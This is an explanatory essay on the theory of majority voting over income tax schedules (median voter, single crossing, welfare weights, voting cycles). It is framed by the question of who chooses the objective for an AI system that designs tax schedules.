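# Voting over tax progressivity: theory, evidence and the choice of an AI tax designer's objective

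## Tax schedules, majority votes and welfare weights

An income tax schedule sets how much tax a person owes at each level of income. In a democracy, citizens elect the legislators who write the schedule, and in some places, including Swiss cantons and a number of US states, they also vote on tax rates directly. Since the 1940s, economists and political scientists have developed theories to predict the outcomes of such majority votes, especially how steep a tax a majority will choose when most voters earn less than the average. Economists who study optimal taxation look instead for the schedule that is best for society as a whole, so they first need a formula for "best". Computer programs that search for good tax schedules have recently brought these two lines of work together, because someone has to choose what the programs optimize.

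### Marginal and average rates

The marginal tax rate is the share of the next unit of income that a person pays in tax, and the average tax rate is that person's total tax divided by total income. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an entrepreneur who earns about $180,000 under a bracket schedule. The next dollar is taxed at 32 percent, but the tax on the whole income is only about 22 percent. The marginal rate matters when deciding whether to work an extra hour, while the average rate determines how much is left to live on. Marginal rates can be negative, as with the US Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid work that grows with earnings over the lowest range of incomes.

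A tax is progressive if its average rate rises with income, and marginal-rate progressive if its marginal rate rises too. A linear tax charges one rate on all income and returns the proceeds as an equal payment to everyone. Under a nonlinear schedule, the marginal rate can vary with income.

Suppose three people earn 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000. A linear tax of 30 percent collects 54,000 from them and pays 18,000 back to each. A bracketed tax charges 15 percent on income up to 30,000, 30 percent from there to 60,000, and 50 percent above that. If nobody changes how much they work, the bracketed tax also collects 54,000, so the equal payment stays at 18,000. In the table, "net tax" means tax minus this payment, so a negative figure is money received.

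| Income | Linear: marginal rate | Linear: net tax | Linear: average rate | Brackets: marginal rate | Brackets: net tax | Brackets: average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30% | −12,000 | −60% | 15% | −15,000 | −75% |
| 40,000 | 30% | −6,000 | −15% | 30% | −10,500 | −26% |
| 120,000 | 30% | 18,000 | 15% | 50% | 25,500 | 21% |

Both taxes are progressive. The flat tax is progressive because everyone receives the same 18,000, which is a larger share of a small income than of a large one. Only the bracket schedule is marginal-rate progressive.

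People change how much they work and how much income they report when tax rates change. Economists measure this by the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of an extra dollar kept after tax rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.25, the top earner, who keeps 50 cents of an extra dollar under the brackets instead of 70, would report roughly 8 percent less income, and the tax office would collect nearly 5,000 less from that person than the table shows.

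Linear taxes are popular in theory because voters then disagree only about the tax rate, which determines the lump-sum payment once the budget has to balance. A full nonlinear schedule has a rate at every income, so voters must choose very many numbers at once. However, *Politics and Income Taxes* (Berliant and Boyer, 2022) points out that for a linear tax there is generally some nonlinear one that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

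### The voter in the middle

In pairwise majority voting, voters compare options two at a time. If the three earners vote between the linear tax and the brackets, and each wants only to keep the most money, the brackets win by two votes to one, because the two lower earners gain 3,000 and 4,500 while the top earner loses 7,500. An option that no other option defeats is a majority winner, or Condorcet winner. When every contest has a clear victor, there can be at most one majority winner, because two would each have to beat the other, as Vlek explains in the lecture slides *Duncan Black*. There may also be none, as when A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A. Votes over whole tax schedules easily produce such voting cycles.

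In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found that single-peaked preferences rule out cycles. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, each voter has one favourite point on it, and each voter prefers the nearer of any two points on the same side of that favourite. Black's median voter theorem holds that, with an odd number of such voters, the majority winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Suppose three voters want tax rates of 10, 25 and 40 percent. A rate of 25 percent beats any higher rate with the votes of the first two, and any lower rate with the votes of the last two. The distance of the other two favourites from 25 does not affect the result, so 25 still wins if the third voter's favourite rises from 40 to 70 percent.

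*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that with an even number of voters, there is usually a small range of positions between the two middle voters' favourites that no alternative can beat. Requiring more than a simple majority widens this range, which makes existing law harder to change. For example, if five voters want tax rates of 10, 20, 25, 30 and 40 percent and a change needs four votes, they cannot replace any rate from 20 to 30 percent once it is in force.

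In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) applied the idea to elections. He assumed that parties adopt policies only to win office, and placed them on a scale from 0 to 100 among voters with single-peaked preferences. If most voters sit near the centre, parties that start at 25 and 75 both move towards 50. People often quote this result without the condition that most voters sit near the centre. Downs also allowed voters at the extremes to abstain when the parties became too alike, in which case the parties move apart if the electorate is polarized. *Downs and Two Party Convergence* (Grofman 2004) goes further and concludes from later work that we should not in general expect parties to converge.

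Taxes cause trouble for single-peakedness even when the choice is one flat rate. Someone who works at a low rate, and would stop working and live on the payment at a high one, may like the middling rate least. That is why the theory of tax votes leans on a different condition. Preferences satisfy single crossing if, whenever a poorer voter prefers the less redistributive of two taxes, every richer voter does too. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, gives a three-voter example that translates into taxes like this:

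- The rich voter ranks the rates 10, 30, 50 percent, from best to worst.
- The middle voter ranks them 10, 50, 30.
- The poor voter ranks them 50, 30, 10.

Each of the three rates is some voter's last choice, so no ordering of the rates makes all three voters' preferences single-peaked. Single crossing still holds for every pair of rates, and the middle voter's favourite, 10 percent, beats each of the other two by two votes to one.

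Single-peakedness requires an order of the options, while single crossing also requires an order of the voters, which determines the median voter. This is useful for taxes because voters are easy to rank by income, but whole income distributions have no obvious left-to-right order. Neither condition implies the other. The classic results of Roberts, and of Meltzer and Richard, on votes over a flat tax rate rest on single crossing. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several conditions in the earlier literature either imply single crossing or are equivalent to it.

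Both conditions also remove the incentive to lie about preferences. With three or more options and no limits on what people may prefer, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorship is the only kind of voting rule nobody can manipulate. On a single-peaked issue, the median rule also works: everyone names a favourite rate, and the median of those rates becomes law. If the median is 25, a voter who wants 40 gains nothing by naming 90, since the median stays at 25, and naming a rate below 25 can only move the result further from 40. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median rule has this property when preferences are single-peaked, and Saporiti proved the counterpart for single crossing.

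Much of this reassurance is lost when the choice has several dimensions. The best-known remedy is to require a larger majority. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no rival can win 64 percent of the vote against the mean voter's preferred option.

### Welfare functions and welfare weights

A ballot that records only people's preferences leaves out how much each person stands to gain or lose. A social welfare function accounts for this by combining everyone's wellbeing into one number to be maximized. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, describe a family of these functions with a single parameter, *p*. Each function raises each person's wellbeing to the power *p*, takes the average, then takes the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the plain average, or utilitarian function, which gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight. At *p*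 = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, or Nash function, which is high only when wellbeing is both high and fairly even. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the maximin function, also called egalitarian or Rawlsian, which puts all the weight on the worst-off.

How much the choice matters is easy to see with three invented taxes, each of which gives three voters a certain amount of wellbeing.

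| Tax | Poorest voter | Middle voter | Richest voter | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 13 | 18 | 1 |

Tax A is the majority winner: the middle and richest voters prefer it to B, and the poorest and middle voters prefer it to C. A utilitarian planner would pick C, while a planner using the maximin or Nash function would pick B. When A defeats B, the two voters in the majority gain one point each and the poorest loses three, but the ballots don't record the size of these gains and losses.

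Choosing which column to follow requires a value judgment as well as arithmetic. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) credits the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson with the point that any specific welfare function rests on value judgments. In 1957, Downs complained that people were neither clear about what "social welfare" meant nor agreed on how to maximize it.

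Tax economists often measure people's gains in money instead of wellbeing, and use welfare weights to add them up. A person's welfare weight is how much an extra dollar for that person counts in the total. People can have different welfare weights even when everyone's wellbeing counts equally. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of spending, an extra dollar adds three times as much wellbeing for someone who spends $20,000 as for someone who spends $60,000, so a utilitarian gives the poorer person three times the welfare weight.

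Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed starting from the weights instead of the overall formula. A small reform that leaves the budget unchanged is then desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. The weights can reflect ideas of fairness unrelated to wellbeing, such as whether a person grew up poor or would work if there were no benefits. But the method applies only to small changes around an existing tax system. It cannot rank two schedules that both pass the test, which would be awkward for a program that has to score every schedule it tries.

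For a linear tax their result is short. With *e* for the elasticity of taxable income, the best rate is

*t* = (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *e*)

where *g* is the average income with each person counted by welfare weight, divided by the ordinary average income. The three earners from the first table have an average income of 60,000. With *e* = 0.25 and equal weight on everyone's money, *g* is 1 and the best rate is zero. Put all the weight on the poorest earner and *g* falls to one third, for a rate of 73 percent. Put all of it on the middle earner and *g* is two thirds, for a rate of 57 percent.

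The 57 percent rate is also the one a self-interested middle earner would choose. If the median voter decides a majority vote, the result is therefore the same as under a welfare function that puts all the weight on that person. Berliant and Boyer note that the median voter's preferred tax may differ from the utilitarian one, and that it is unclear why political competition would produce any particular set of weights. Saez and Stantcheva take society's preferences as given and do not consider the politics.

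### The objective of an AI tax designer

An AI tax designer is an AI system that searches for the tax schedule that scores highest on a given objective. In *The AI Economist*, an early example by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), simulated workers learned by trial and error how to earn under a given schedule, while a planning program learned which bracket rates raised its score. The paper lists as an advantage that the designer is "free to choose any policy objective". The two objectives it used were wellbeing weighted by the inverse of each person's pre-tax income, and equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that the highest-scoring schedule depends on the choice of objective. Karten and colleagues also used inverse income, so the wellbeing of someone on 20,000 counts six times as much as that of someone on 120,000. The search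 could not have produced this ratio, because it needs an objective before it can compare two schedules. A more capable system would find the high-scoring schedule sooner, but someone would still have to specify the objective.

In a laboratory, the researchers choose the AI tax designer's objective. If a public used such a system to set its own taxes, the natural proposal would be to let the public choose the objective by voting. The theory above suggests two worries about this. There may be no majority winner, in which case the result depends on who arranges the vote. If there is one, it may serve the middle voter and give little weight to what others gain or lose.

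### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show whether a majority winner exists, and whose favourite it is, if voters have certain preferences and vote on them. Testing whether real voters fit these assumptions requires data, and each kind of data has its own weakness. In laboratory votes, the experimenter assigns the incomes and knows which tax would leave each participant with the most money, and so can see any departure from self-interest. However, the groups and the sums of money involved are small.

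Comparisons across countries and states use real budgets and whole electorates, but they make it hard to tell cause from coincidence. *Why is there so little redistribution?* (Lind, 2005) shows one problem. The theory concerns inequality before tax, while most published figures measure inequality after tax. Lind simulated 1,000 societies with random tax rates and still found that those with more inequality after tax had lower taxes. A researcher could easily mistake this pattern for evidence against the median voter theorem.

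Extensions of the right to vote come closer to an experiment, because many poorer people join the electorate at a known date, though countries that widened the franchise were usually changing in other ways too. Referendums record actual choices between actual taxes, but voters can only accept or reject what someone else has drafted. Surveys can explore what people know about a tax and why they favour it, but respondents face no consequences for their answers. Simulated electorates are newer. In one version of the economy built by Karten and colleagues, language models playing workers vote each year on whether to keep their tax planner. This is an inexpensive way to try out a procedure, but it only shows how a language model plays a voter.

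## Theory of voting on a single tax rate

The simplest model of a vote on income tax has one flat rate, fixed incomes, and revenue returned to everyone in equal payments. The economist Duncan Foley analyzed it in 1967, assuming that voters care only about their own after-tax income. Raising the rate by one percentage point costs a voter 1 percent of their own income and raises the equal payment by 1 percent of the average income. Everyone below the average therefore wants a rate of 100 percent, and everyone above it wants zero. A few very high incomes pull the average up, so most people earn less than the average, and the majority votes for a rate of 100 percent, which leaves everyone with the same after-tax income.

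Kramer and Snyder (1983), in *Fairness, Self-Interest, and the Politics of the Progressive Income Tax*, call the prediction of complete equality empirically implausible, since actual income taxes redistribute only modestly. The prediction does not depend on voters being selfish. Kramer and Snyder also describe a 1973 model by Hamada in which voters support whichever tax they think gives society the greatest total wellbeing, and with fixed incomes these voters too choose complete equality.

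### Why voters stop short of 100 percent

In *Individual welfare, majority voting, and the properties of a linear income tax*, Romer (1975) modeled voters who choose how much to work. At a rate of 100 percent nobody would work and there would be nothing to share, so even a voter with no earnings wants a lower rate. Romer gave everyone the same Cobb–Douglas utility function, in which wellbeing is the product of after-tax income and leisure, each raised to a fixed power. He allowed only tax rates at which everyone works. Preferences over rates are then single-peaked, and the winning rate usually lies between zero and 100 percent.

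Romer's limit on tax rates rules out the case from the previous section in which a person would stop working at a high rate and so likes a middling rate least. Such a person's preferences have two peaks, one at a low rate and one at a high rate. Kramer and Snyder note that without the limit there may be no majority winner. They add that in some versions of Romer's model the winning tax is regressive, with a fixed charge on everyone instead of a payment to everyone.

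Kevin Roberts showed in 1977 that a majority winner exists even when preferences have two peaks, provided that taxes never change the order of incomes. If a surgeon earns more than a nurse under one tax, the surgeon must not earn less than the nurse under another. Roberts called this condition hierarchical adherence, and Gans and Smart later showed that it is equivalent to single crossing in votes on redistribution. A richer voter has more earnings to lose from a higher rate but receives the same payment, so between any two rates, poorer voters favour the higher one and richer voters the lower.

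It follows, as in Black's theorem, that the median earner's favourite rate beats any other. Preferences also have two peaks when incomes are fixed, if voters choose an exemption (an amount of income free of tax) along with the flat rate. Foley had assumed that preferences over such taxes were single-peaked. *Voting over flat taxes in an endowment economy* (1996) proves that a majority winner exists even though they are not.

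*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) used these results to explain why taxes and spending had grown faster than output in most democracies for thirty years or more. In its model, people differ only in productivity, meaning how much they can produce in an hour. They choose their hours, and those below a certain productivity do not work and live on the equal payment. The government only redistributes, and it balances its budget. If people want to consume more as they become richer, those with higher productivity have higher incomes under every tax, so incomes have the fixed order that Roberts's argument requires.

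Under majority rule with universal suffrage, the decisive voter is the one with the median income. A decisive voter who does not work prefers the tax rate that collects the most revenue. Among voters who work, the preferred rate falls as productivity rises, and reaches zero at average productivity. The same reasoning would apply to a dictator, who must also take into account that people work less when taxes are higher.

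### The median voter's favourite rate

A simplified version of the model gives an exact rate. Suppose that wellbeing equals after-tax income, including the equal payment, minus a cost of working, and that everyone's earnings have the same elasticity, *e*. Let *a* be the voter's income divided by the average income. This ratio is the same at every tax rate because a higher rate reduces all incomes by the same proportion.

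Suppose a voter earns 48,000 and the average income is 60,000, so *a* is 0.8. The elasticity is 0.25, and someone proposes raising the tax rate from 30 to 31 percent.

- The voter pays 480 more in tax.
- If nobody worked less, the equal payment would rise by 600, which is 1 percent of the average income.
- People do work less. They used to keep 70 cents of each extra dollar and now keep 69, so average income falls by about 0.36 percent, or 214. The government loses 30 percent of that, which takes 64 off the payment.

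The voter comes out 56 ahead and supports the increase. We can leave the voter's own cut in hours out of the sum because they had already chosen the hours that suited them best, so the pay they give up on the last hour is worth about the same to them as the free time. At a rate of 60 percent, with the same incomes, one more point would cut the payment by 225 instead of 64, and the voter would lose 105.

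In general, a voter gains from a higher rate as long as 1 − *a* is greater than *e* × *t* / (1 − *t*). The left side is the voter's advantage from earning less than the average. The right side is the revenue lost because people work less, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 100 percent. The two sides are equal at

*t* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + *e*)

For *a* = 0.8 this is 44 percent if the elasticity is 0.25, and 17 percent if it is 1.

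| Voter's income relative to the average (*a*) | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 29% | 17% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A voter with no earnings lives on the payment alone, so they choose 1 / (1 + *e*), the rate that raises the most revenue. For voters with above-average earnings, the formula gives a negative rate, which is a subsidy for earnings funded by an equal charge on everyone. Meltzer and Richard do not allow negative rates, so these voters choose zero in their model.

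Their own formula is slightly more complicated because it includes the effect of the payment itself on work. Let *m* be the average income divided by the decisive voter's income, *p* the elasticity of average income with respect to the equal payment, and *w* its elasticity with respect to the after-tax wage. The chosen rate is then

*t* = (*m* − 1 + *p*) / (*m* − 1 + *p* + *mw*)

People work less when the payment is larger, so *p* is negative, which lowers the rate. If the payment has no effect on work, *p* is zero, and dividing the top and bottom by *m* gives the simpler formula.

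The row for 0.7 roughly describes the United States. Piketty and Saez (2012), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, put median earnings there at about 70 percent of average earnings and consider 0.25 a reasonable elasticity, which gives a predicted tax rate of 55 percent. They report that most estimates of the elasticity lie between 0.1 and 0.4, and the predicted rate falls from 75 to 43 percent over that range. They take the actual US rate to be about 35 percent, and the model comes close to this only with an elasticity of about 0.5. Comparing the predicted tax rate with the actual one therefore also tests the assumed elasticity.

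### The welfare function behind the vote

The favourite-rate formula is the optimal linear tax formula from the previous section, with *a* in place of *g*. A majority vote on a flat tax therefore picks the rate that maximizes a welfare function with all the weight on the median earner.

The tax rate alone does not show how narrow this is. With the previous section's incomes of 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000 and an elasticity of 0.25, the middle earner again chooses 57 percent. A planner who values an extra dollar at 1.6 for the poorest person, 1 for the middle one and 0.4 for the richest also chooses 57 percent, because the weighted average income is 40,000, the same as the middle earner's income. If the poorest person's income falls to zero and the richest person's rises to 140,000, the average and median stay the same, so the vote still gives 57 percent, but the planner, using the same weights,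 now chooses 65 percent.

Piketty and Saez make a similar comparison with US earnings, again at an elasticity of 0.25. A utilitarian planner whose welfare weights are inversely proportional to after-tax income would choose a tax rate of 61 percent, and one who cares only about the worst-off would choose 80 percent. The median earner would choose 55 percent, which is fairly close to the utilitarian rate, but the voting model does not require the two rates to be close.

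The winning tax rate does not have to be popular. Meltzer and Richard point out that nearly every voter would prefer some other rate, so an overwhelming majority can criticize the tax even though no alternative can defeat it in a vote. A poll that finds most people unhappy with the tax rate is therefore not evidence against the model.

### Three predictions

In theory, the chosen tax rate rises when the median income falls relative to the average. If the median earner's income falls from 80 to 70 percent of the average, the rate rises from 44 to 55 percent at an elasticity of 0.25. Changes in inequality that leave this ratio the same have no effect, even if the poorest person loses everything. Meltzer and Richard derived the prediction by holding the elasticities constant, and they acknowledged that it is weaker without that assumption. *Fairness and Direct Democracy* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi,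 2006) traces it to a special case in which wellbeing is linear in consumption and the cost of work rises with the square of hours. The prediction is therefore less general than the result that the median earner decides the rate.

A poorer electorate should also choose higher taxes. Suppose five people earn 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 170,000, an average of 60,000. If only the three richest can vote, the median voter earns the average and wants no tax. If all five can vote, the median voter earns 40,000 and wants a 57 percent tax at an elasticity of 0.25. Politicians and philosophers argued about this long before economists modelled it. In 1861, as Lind recounts, John Stuart Mill wanted only taxpayers to elect the assembly that votes on taxes. Meltzer and Richard thought the growth of public pensions had worked like an extension of the franchise, since retired people gain from taxes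 on wages they no longer earn.

Taxes should be lower where people respond to them more strongly. For the US median earner, an increase in the elasticity from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the favourite rate from 55 to 38 percent. Part of this response is tax avoidance, such as taking pay as untaxed benefits. Piketty and Saez argue that governments can reduce avoidance by closing loopholes. A median voter who wants more redistribution could therefore support a higher rate or a tax that is harder to avoid, but in the model people vote only on the rate.

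### What the model takes for granted

The model depends on several simplifying assumptions, which *Testing Theories of Redistribution* (Huber, Machtei and Stephens, 2023) lists before testing the model against rival theories. Different evidence bears on each assumption.

- There is one tax rate. Real schedules have several, and Kramer and Snyder report that top rates in the mid-1970s ranged from about 40 percent in Denmark to 83 percent in Great Britain. A flat tax could still be a fair description for most people. In Great Britain and Australia, taxpayers near the bottom, in the middle and near the top of the distribution all faced the same marginal rate. Once voters can set several rates, however, voting cycles return.
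- Everyone receives the same payment. Many actual benefits go to people who are old, sick or out of work, and middle earners may value them as insurance. Budget data on who gains from redistribution can show how far this departs from the model.
- Everyone votes. If poorer people stay at home more often, the decisive voter is richer than the median earner and wants a lower tax. Extensions of the franchise and differences in turnout provide evidence on this.
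- Voters are selfish. Laboratory votes test this most directly.
- Voters are well informed. Meltzer and Richard defended this by arguing that people can see that taxes and government have grown without knowing the details of any programme. But the median voter in their model also has to know the average income and how much less others would work at a higher rate, which is much harder. Surveys about particular taxes show what people actually know.
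- Redistribution is the only issue. In an election people may vote on religion or ethnicity instead, or choose a party for reasons unrelated to tax. Referendums on a single tax come closer to what the model assumes.

In *The Politics of Flat Taxes*, Carroll, Dolmas and Young (2018) let voters choose separate flat rates on different tax bases. They simulate an economy in which people's income and wealth change over time and voters consider the future. The vote usually had a unique winner, even though it covered several tax rates. The winning policy taxed capital income and consumption but not labour income, and generally paid low transfers. The large transfers in the simple model may therefore depend on labour income being the only thing voters can tax.

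### Mobility, luck and fairness

Real votes have often differed from the model's predictions. In the data Huber and colleagues analyzed, for example, a larger gap between average and median income was associated with less redistribution. Berliant and Boyer describe how such findings led theorists to change the model's assumptions about voters' motives but not about the vote itself.

One line of work gives voters a future. In 2001 the economists Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok examined the prospect of upward mobility, the idea that people below the average oppose redistribution because they expect to rise above it. It may sound as if this requires wishful thinking, since not everyone can end up above average, but it does not. Return to the three people earning 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000, and suppose their chances for the next period are these:

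| Income now | Chance of 20,000 | Chance of 40,000 | Chance of 120,000 | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 34,000 |
| 40,000 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 68,000 |
| 120,000 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 78,000 |

The chances in each column add up to 100 percent, so if many people start at each income, the distribution stays as unequal as before. Yet the middle earners expect 68,000, more than the average of 60,000. If today's vote fixes the tax for the next period, a middle earner who cares only about expected income will vote for no tax. This result requires expected income to rise steeply at the bottom and flatten out towards the top, and the tax to last long enough for people to move. It also requires voters not to mind risk much. If a voter's wellbeing grows with the logarithm of income, the middle earner's prospects are worth only as much as a guaranteed income of 54,000,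 so an equal split that gives everyone 60,000 would be better, even though it is less than the voter expects to earn.

Snyder (1985), in *Political and Market Equilibria with Income Taxes*, had earlier studied voters who are unsure of their future earning ability. Optimistic voters may prefer regressive taxes, especially if they do not mind risk, while risk-averse voters who are realistic or pessimistic prefer a flat tax. Mobility can therefore weaken or strengthen demand for redistribution, depending on how voters weigh the chance of rising against the risk of falling.

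Another explanation is based on beliefs about the causes of poverty. In a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos, which Dhami and al-Nowaihi summarize, voters want more redistribution if they think incomes depend on luck, and less if they think incomes depend on effort. High taxes discourage effort, so luck decides a larger share of people's incomes, which confirms the belief that led to the high taxes. Where most people believe incomes depend on effort, taxes are low and people work hard, which confirms their belief too. Two countries with the same technology and tastes could therefore settle at different tax rates, as Europe and the United States seem to have done.

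Other theorists assume that voters care directly about fairness. In Dhami and al-Nowaihi's model, people dislike both having less than others and having more. They proved that these preferences satisfy single crossing, so a majority winner still exists. Greater concern for fairness raises the chosen tax, and so can an increase in poverty. In Lind's model, voters care partly about their own income and partly about the total wellbeing of society. The median earner remains decisive because everyone shares the same social concern, but a fall in the incomes of the poorest can raise taxes even if the median and average incomes stay the same.

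When voters differ in how much they care about fairness, ranking them by income may not rank them by the tax they want, because a selfish voter can want a lower tax than a richer voter who cares about fairness. Dhami and al-Nowaihi found that adding selfish poor voters to an electorate whose median voter cares about fairness can even reduce redistribution. Snyder showed that a majority-winning flat tax exists whether voters are selfish, public-spirited or a mix. However, no general rule determines whether a selfish or a public-spirited electorate would choose the higher rate.

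Fairness and beliefs can explain almost any tax rate unless researchers measure them independently of the tax. Dhami and al-Nowaihi tried this for Sweden and the United States, which have almost the same inequality before taxes and transfers, although Sweden's social spending is about twice as high as a share of output. They measured concern for fairness by aid given through international bodies, which was about nine times as high in Sweden as a share of output. This is a loose measure, because governments have many reasons for giving aid.

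## Theory of voting on whole tax schedules

Unlike the flat tax of the previous section, actual income taxes have brackets, exemptions and credits. A majority that can adjust each of these separately can nearly always lower its own taxes at the expense of everyone else.

### A cycle among three progressive taxes

Suppose that three groups of equal size earn 20, 40 and 100 per person, that these incomes are fixed, and that the government needs to collect 50 in total from every three people, one from each group. Three schedules that raise this amount are:

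| Schedule | Tax on 20 | Tax on 40 | Tax on 100 | Marginal rate up to 20 | Marginal rate from 20 to 40 | Marginal rate above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 41 | 5% | 35% | 55% |
| B | 2 | 9 | 39 | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 7 | 40 | 15% | 20% | 55% |

All three schedules are marginal-rate progressive. A defeats B because the poorest and middle groups pay less under A. B defeats C with the votes of the poorest and richest groups, and C defeats A with the votes of the middle and richest groups. None is a majority winner, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine which one becomes law. A welfare function cannot produce such a cycle, because it gives each schedule a single score. A maximin planner, for example, would rank A above B and B above C.

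The problem in the table also arises with other numbers. *Voting over income taxation* (Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok, 2007) compares it to three people dividing a cake by majority vote. However they divide it, two of them can take part of the third person's slice and share it.

Klor (2003) proves in *On the Popular Support for Progressive Taxation* that every tax schedule can lose to another even when the vote is limited to schedules whose marginal rates either never fall or never rise with income. As long as the richest person keeps some income, a new schedule can cut taxes for everyone up to a point above the median and recover the money from the people above that point. If the richest person keeps nothing, a majority can usually still gain by taxing the poorest more.

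The median earner's favourite schedule is the hardest to defeat. With fixed incomes, everyone below the median pays the same amount under it, and above the median the tax rises in a straight line with income until it takes all of the highest income. It still loses to a schedule that taxes a narrow band of people around the median slightly more and everyone richer slightly less. The poorest people pay the same under both schedules, so in Klor's model they abstain.

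### Plott's condition

In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the restrictive conditions that voters' preferences must meet for a majority winner to exist when a policy has several dimensions. Suppose three voters choose a rate for a lower tax bracket and a rate for an upper one, and each votes for the pair closest to their own favourite. Their favourites are 10 and 50 percent, 20 and 40 percent, and 30 and 30 percent. The pair 20 and 40 defeats every other pair because the other two voters want changes in exactly opposite directions, so no change pleases both.

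Now suppose the third voter wants 30 and 40 percent instead. The pair 21 and 42 is closer than 20 and 40 to the favourites of both the first and the third voter, so it wins. With an odd number of voters, Plott's condition requires the winner to be one voter's favourite and the other voters to form pairs that pull in exactly opposite directions. A small change in one person's preferences upsets this balance, and the balance is even harder to achieve for a full schedule, which has many more than two rates. *On the Political Economy of Nonlinear Income Taxation* (Berliant and Gouveia, 2024) cites Plott's work for the conclusion that a majority winner is highly unlikely.

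If majority voting alone determined tax codes, they would change constantly as new majorities formed. Klor quotes Kramer's 1983 comment that this "picture of perpetual chaos" is hardly plausible, so theorists have looked for restrictions on what voters can propose that would explain why tax codes are stable.

### Popular support for rising marginal rates

Some comparisons have a predictable result. Francisco Marhuenda and Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín proved in 1995 that a schedule with rising marginal rates beats, in a majority vote, any schedule with falling marginal rates that raises the same revenue. This holds if incomes are fixed, the median income is below the average, and the rising-rate schedule treats the poorest person at least as well.

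The proof uses the difference between the two taxes at each income, the rising-rate tax minus the falling-rate tax. This difference curves upwards as income rises, so its value at the average income is no more than its average over all incomes. That average is zero because both schedules raise the same revenue, so a person with the average income pays no more under the rising-rate schedule. The poorest person pays no more either, and since the difference curves upwards, the same is true of everyone in between. If the median income is below the average, these people are a majority.

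Taxes of 10, 15 and 25 on the three groups above also raise 50, with marginal rates that fall from 50 to 25 to 17 percent. A, B and C each defeat this schedule with the votes of the poorest and middle groups. But the theorem does not rank A, B and C against each other, since all three have rising rates.

The condition on the poorest person matters too. Suppose a schedule charges everyone 12 and the richest group another 14. Its marginal rate rises from zero to 23 percent, but it loses a vote against the falling-rate schedule because both the poorest and the richest pay less under the falling-rate schedule.

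Philippe De Donder and Jean Hindriks showed in 2003 that this kind of alliance leads to cycles. They studied quadratic taxes, in which the tax depends on income and income squared, and let people choose how much to work. The middle class can lower its own taxes by making the schedule more progressive at the expense of the rich. The rich and poor can then lower theirs by making it more regressive at the expense of the middle class. A quadratic tax has only three numbers to set, and the budget determines one of them, but this still leaves enough freedom for cycles. A quadratic curve can pass through any three points, so A, B and C could all be quadratic taxes.

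### Two limits on the theorem

A tax can be progressive even if its marginal rate sometimes falls, and the United States had such a schedule from 1988 to 1991. Klor shows that the popular support theorem does not extend to these taxes. In his example, rescaled to a highest income of 100, the average income is 33 and the median is 29. The progressive tax takes 26 percent of income up to 12.5, 74 percent between 12.5 and 25, and 50 percent above 25. Its rival takes 50 percent of income up to 25 and 45 percent above that. The rival is regressive, but the 56 percent of voters who earn more than 25 pay less under it.

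In Klor's other example, people choose their hours. Under a flat tax of 30 percent, with incomes scaled so that the average is 100, the median earner makes 88 and pays 26. The alternative exempts the first 30 of income and taxes the rest at one rate. If nobody changed how much they worked, a rate of 41 percent would raise the same revenue, and the median earner would pay 24. But people work less at the higher rate, and about 8 percent of them earn exactly 30 so that they owe nothing. The rate therefore has to be 48 percent, at which the median earner would owe 28 on the same income. The flat tax wins with 51 percent of the vote, even though most people earn less than the average. The theorem can hold again if the marginal rate has no sudden jumps and people's hours do not depend on the tax, but the brackets in actual schedules create such jumps.

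Carbonell-Nicolau and Ok asked what two parties would propose if they cared only about winning votes. No fixed proposal is safe, because the other party can always defeat it, so they looked for equilibria in which parties choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. They proved that such equilibria exist for general schedules when incomes are fixed. If the parties can propose only schedules with steadily rising or steadily falling rates, they almost surely choose rising ones. With only minimal restrictions on schedules, there is generally an equilibrium in which a party sometimes proposes one without steadily rising rates. Having more poor voters than rich ones is therefore not enough to explain why nearly all rich democracies have rising statutory rates. An explanation also needs a reason why parties do not propose other schedules.

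### Smaller menus

The usual way to get a majority winner back is to let people vote on only some schedules. A modest step beyond the flat tax is to exempt part of everyone's income and charge one rate on the rest. This involves two numbers, but the revenue requirement ties them together. For the groups earning 20, 40 and 100:

| Exemption | Rate needed to raise 50 | Tax on 20 | Tax on 40 | Tax on 100 |
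|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 6.25 | 12.50 | 31.25 |
| 20 | 50% | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

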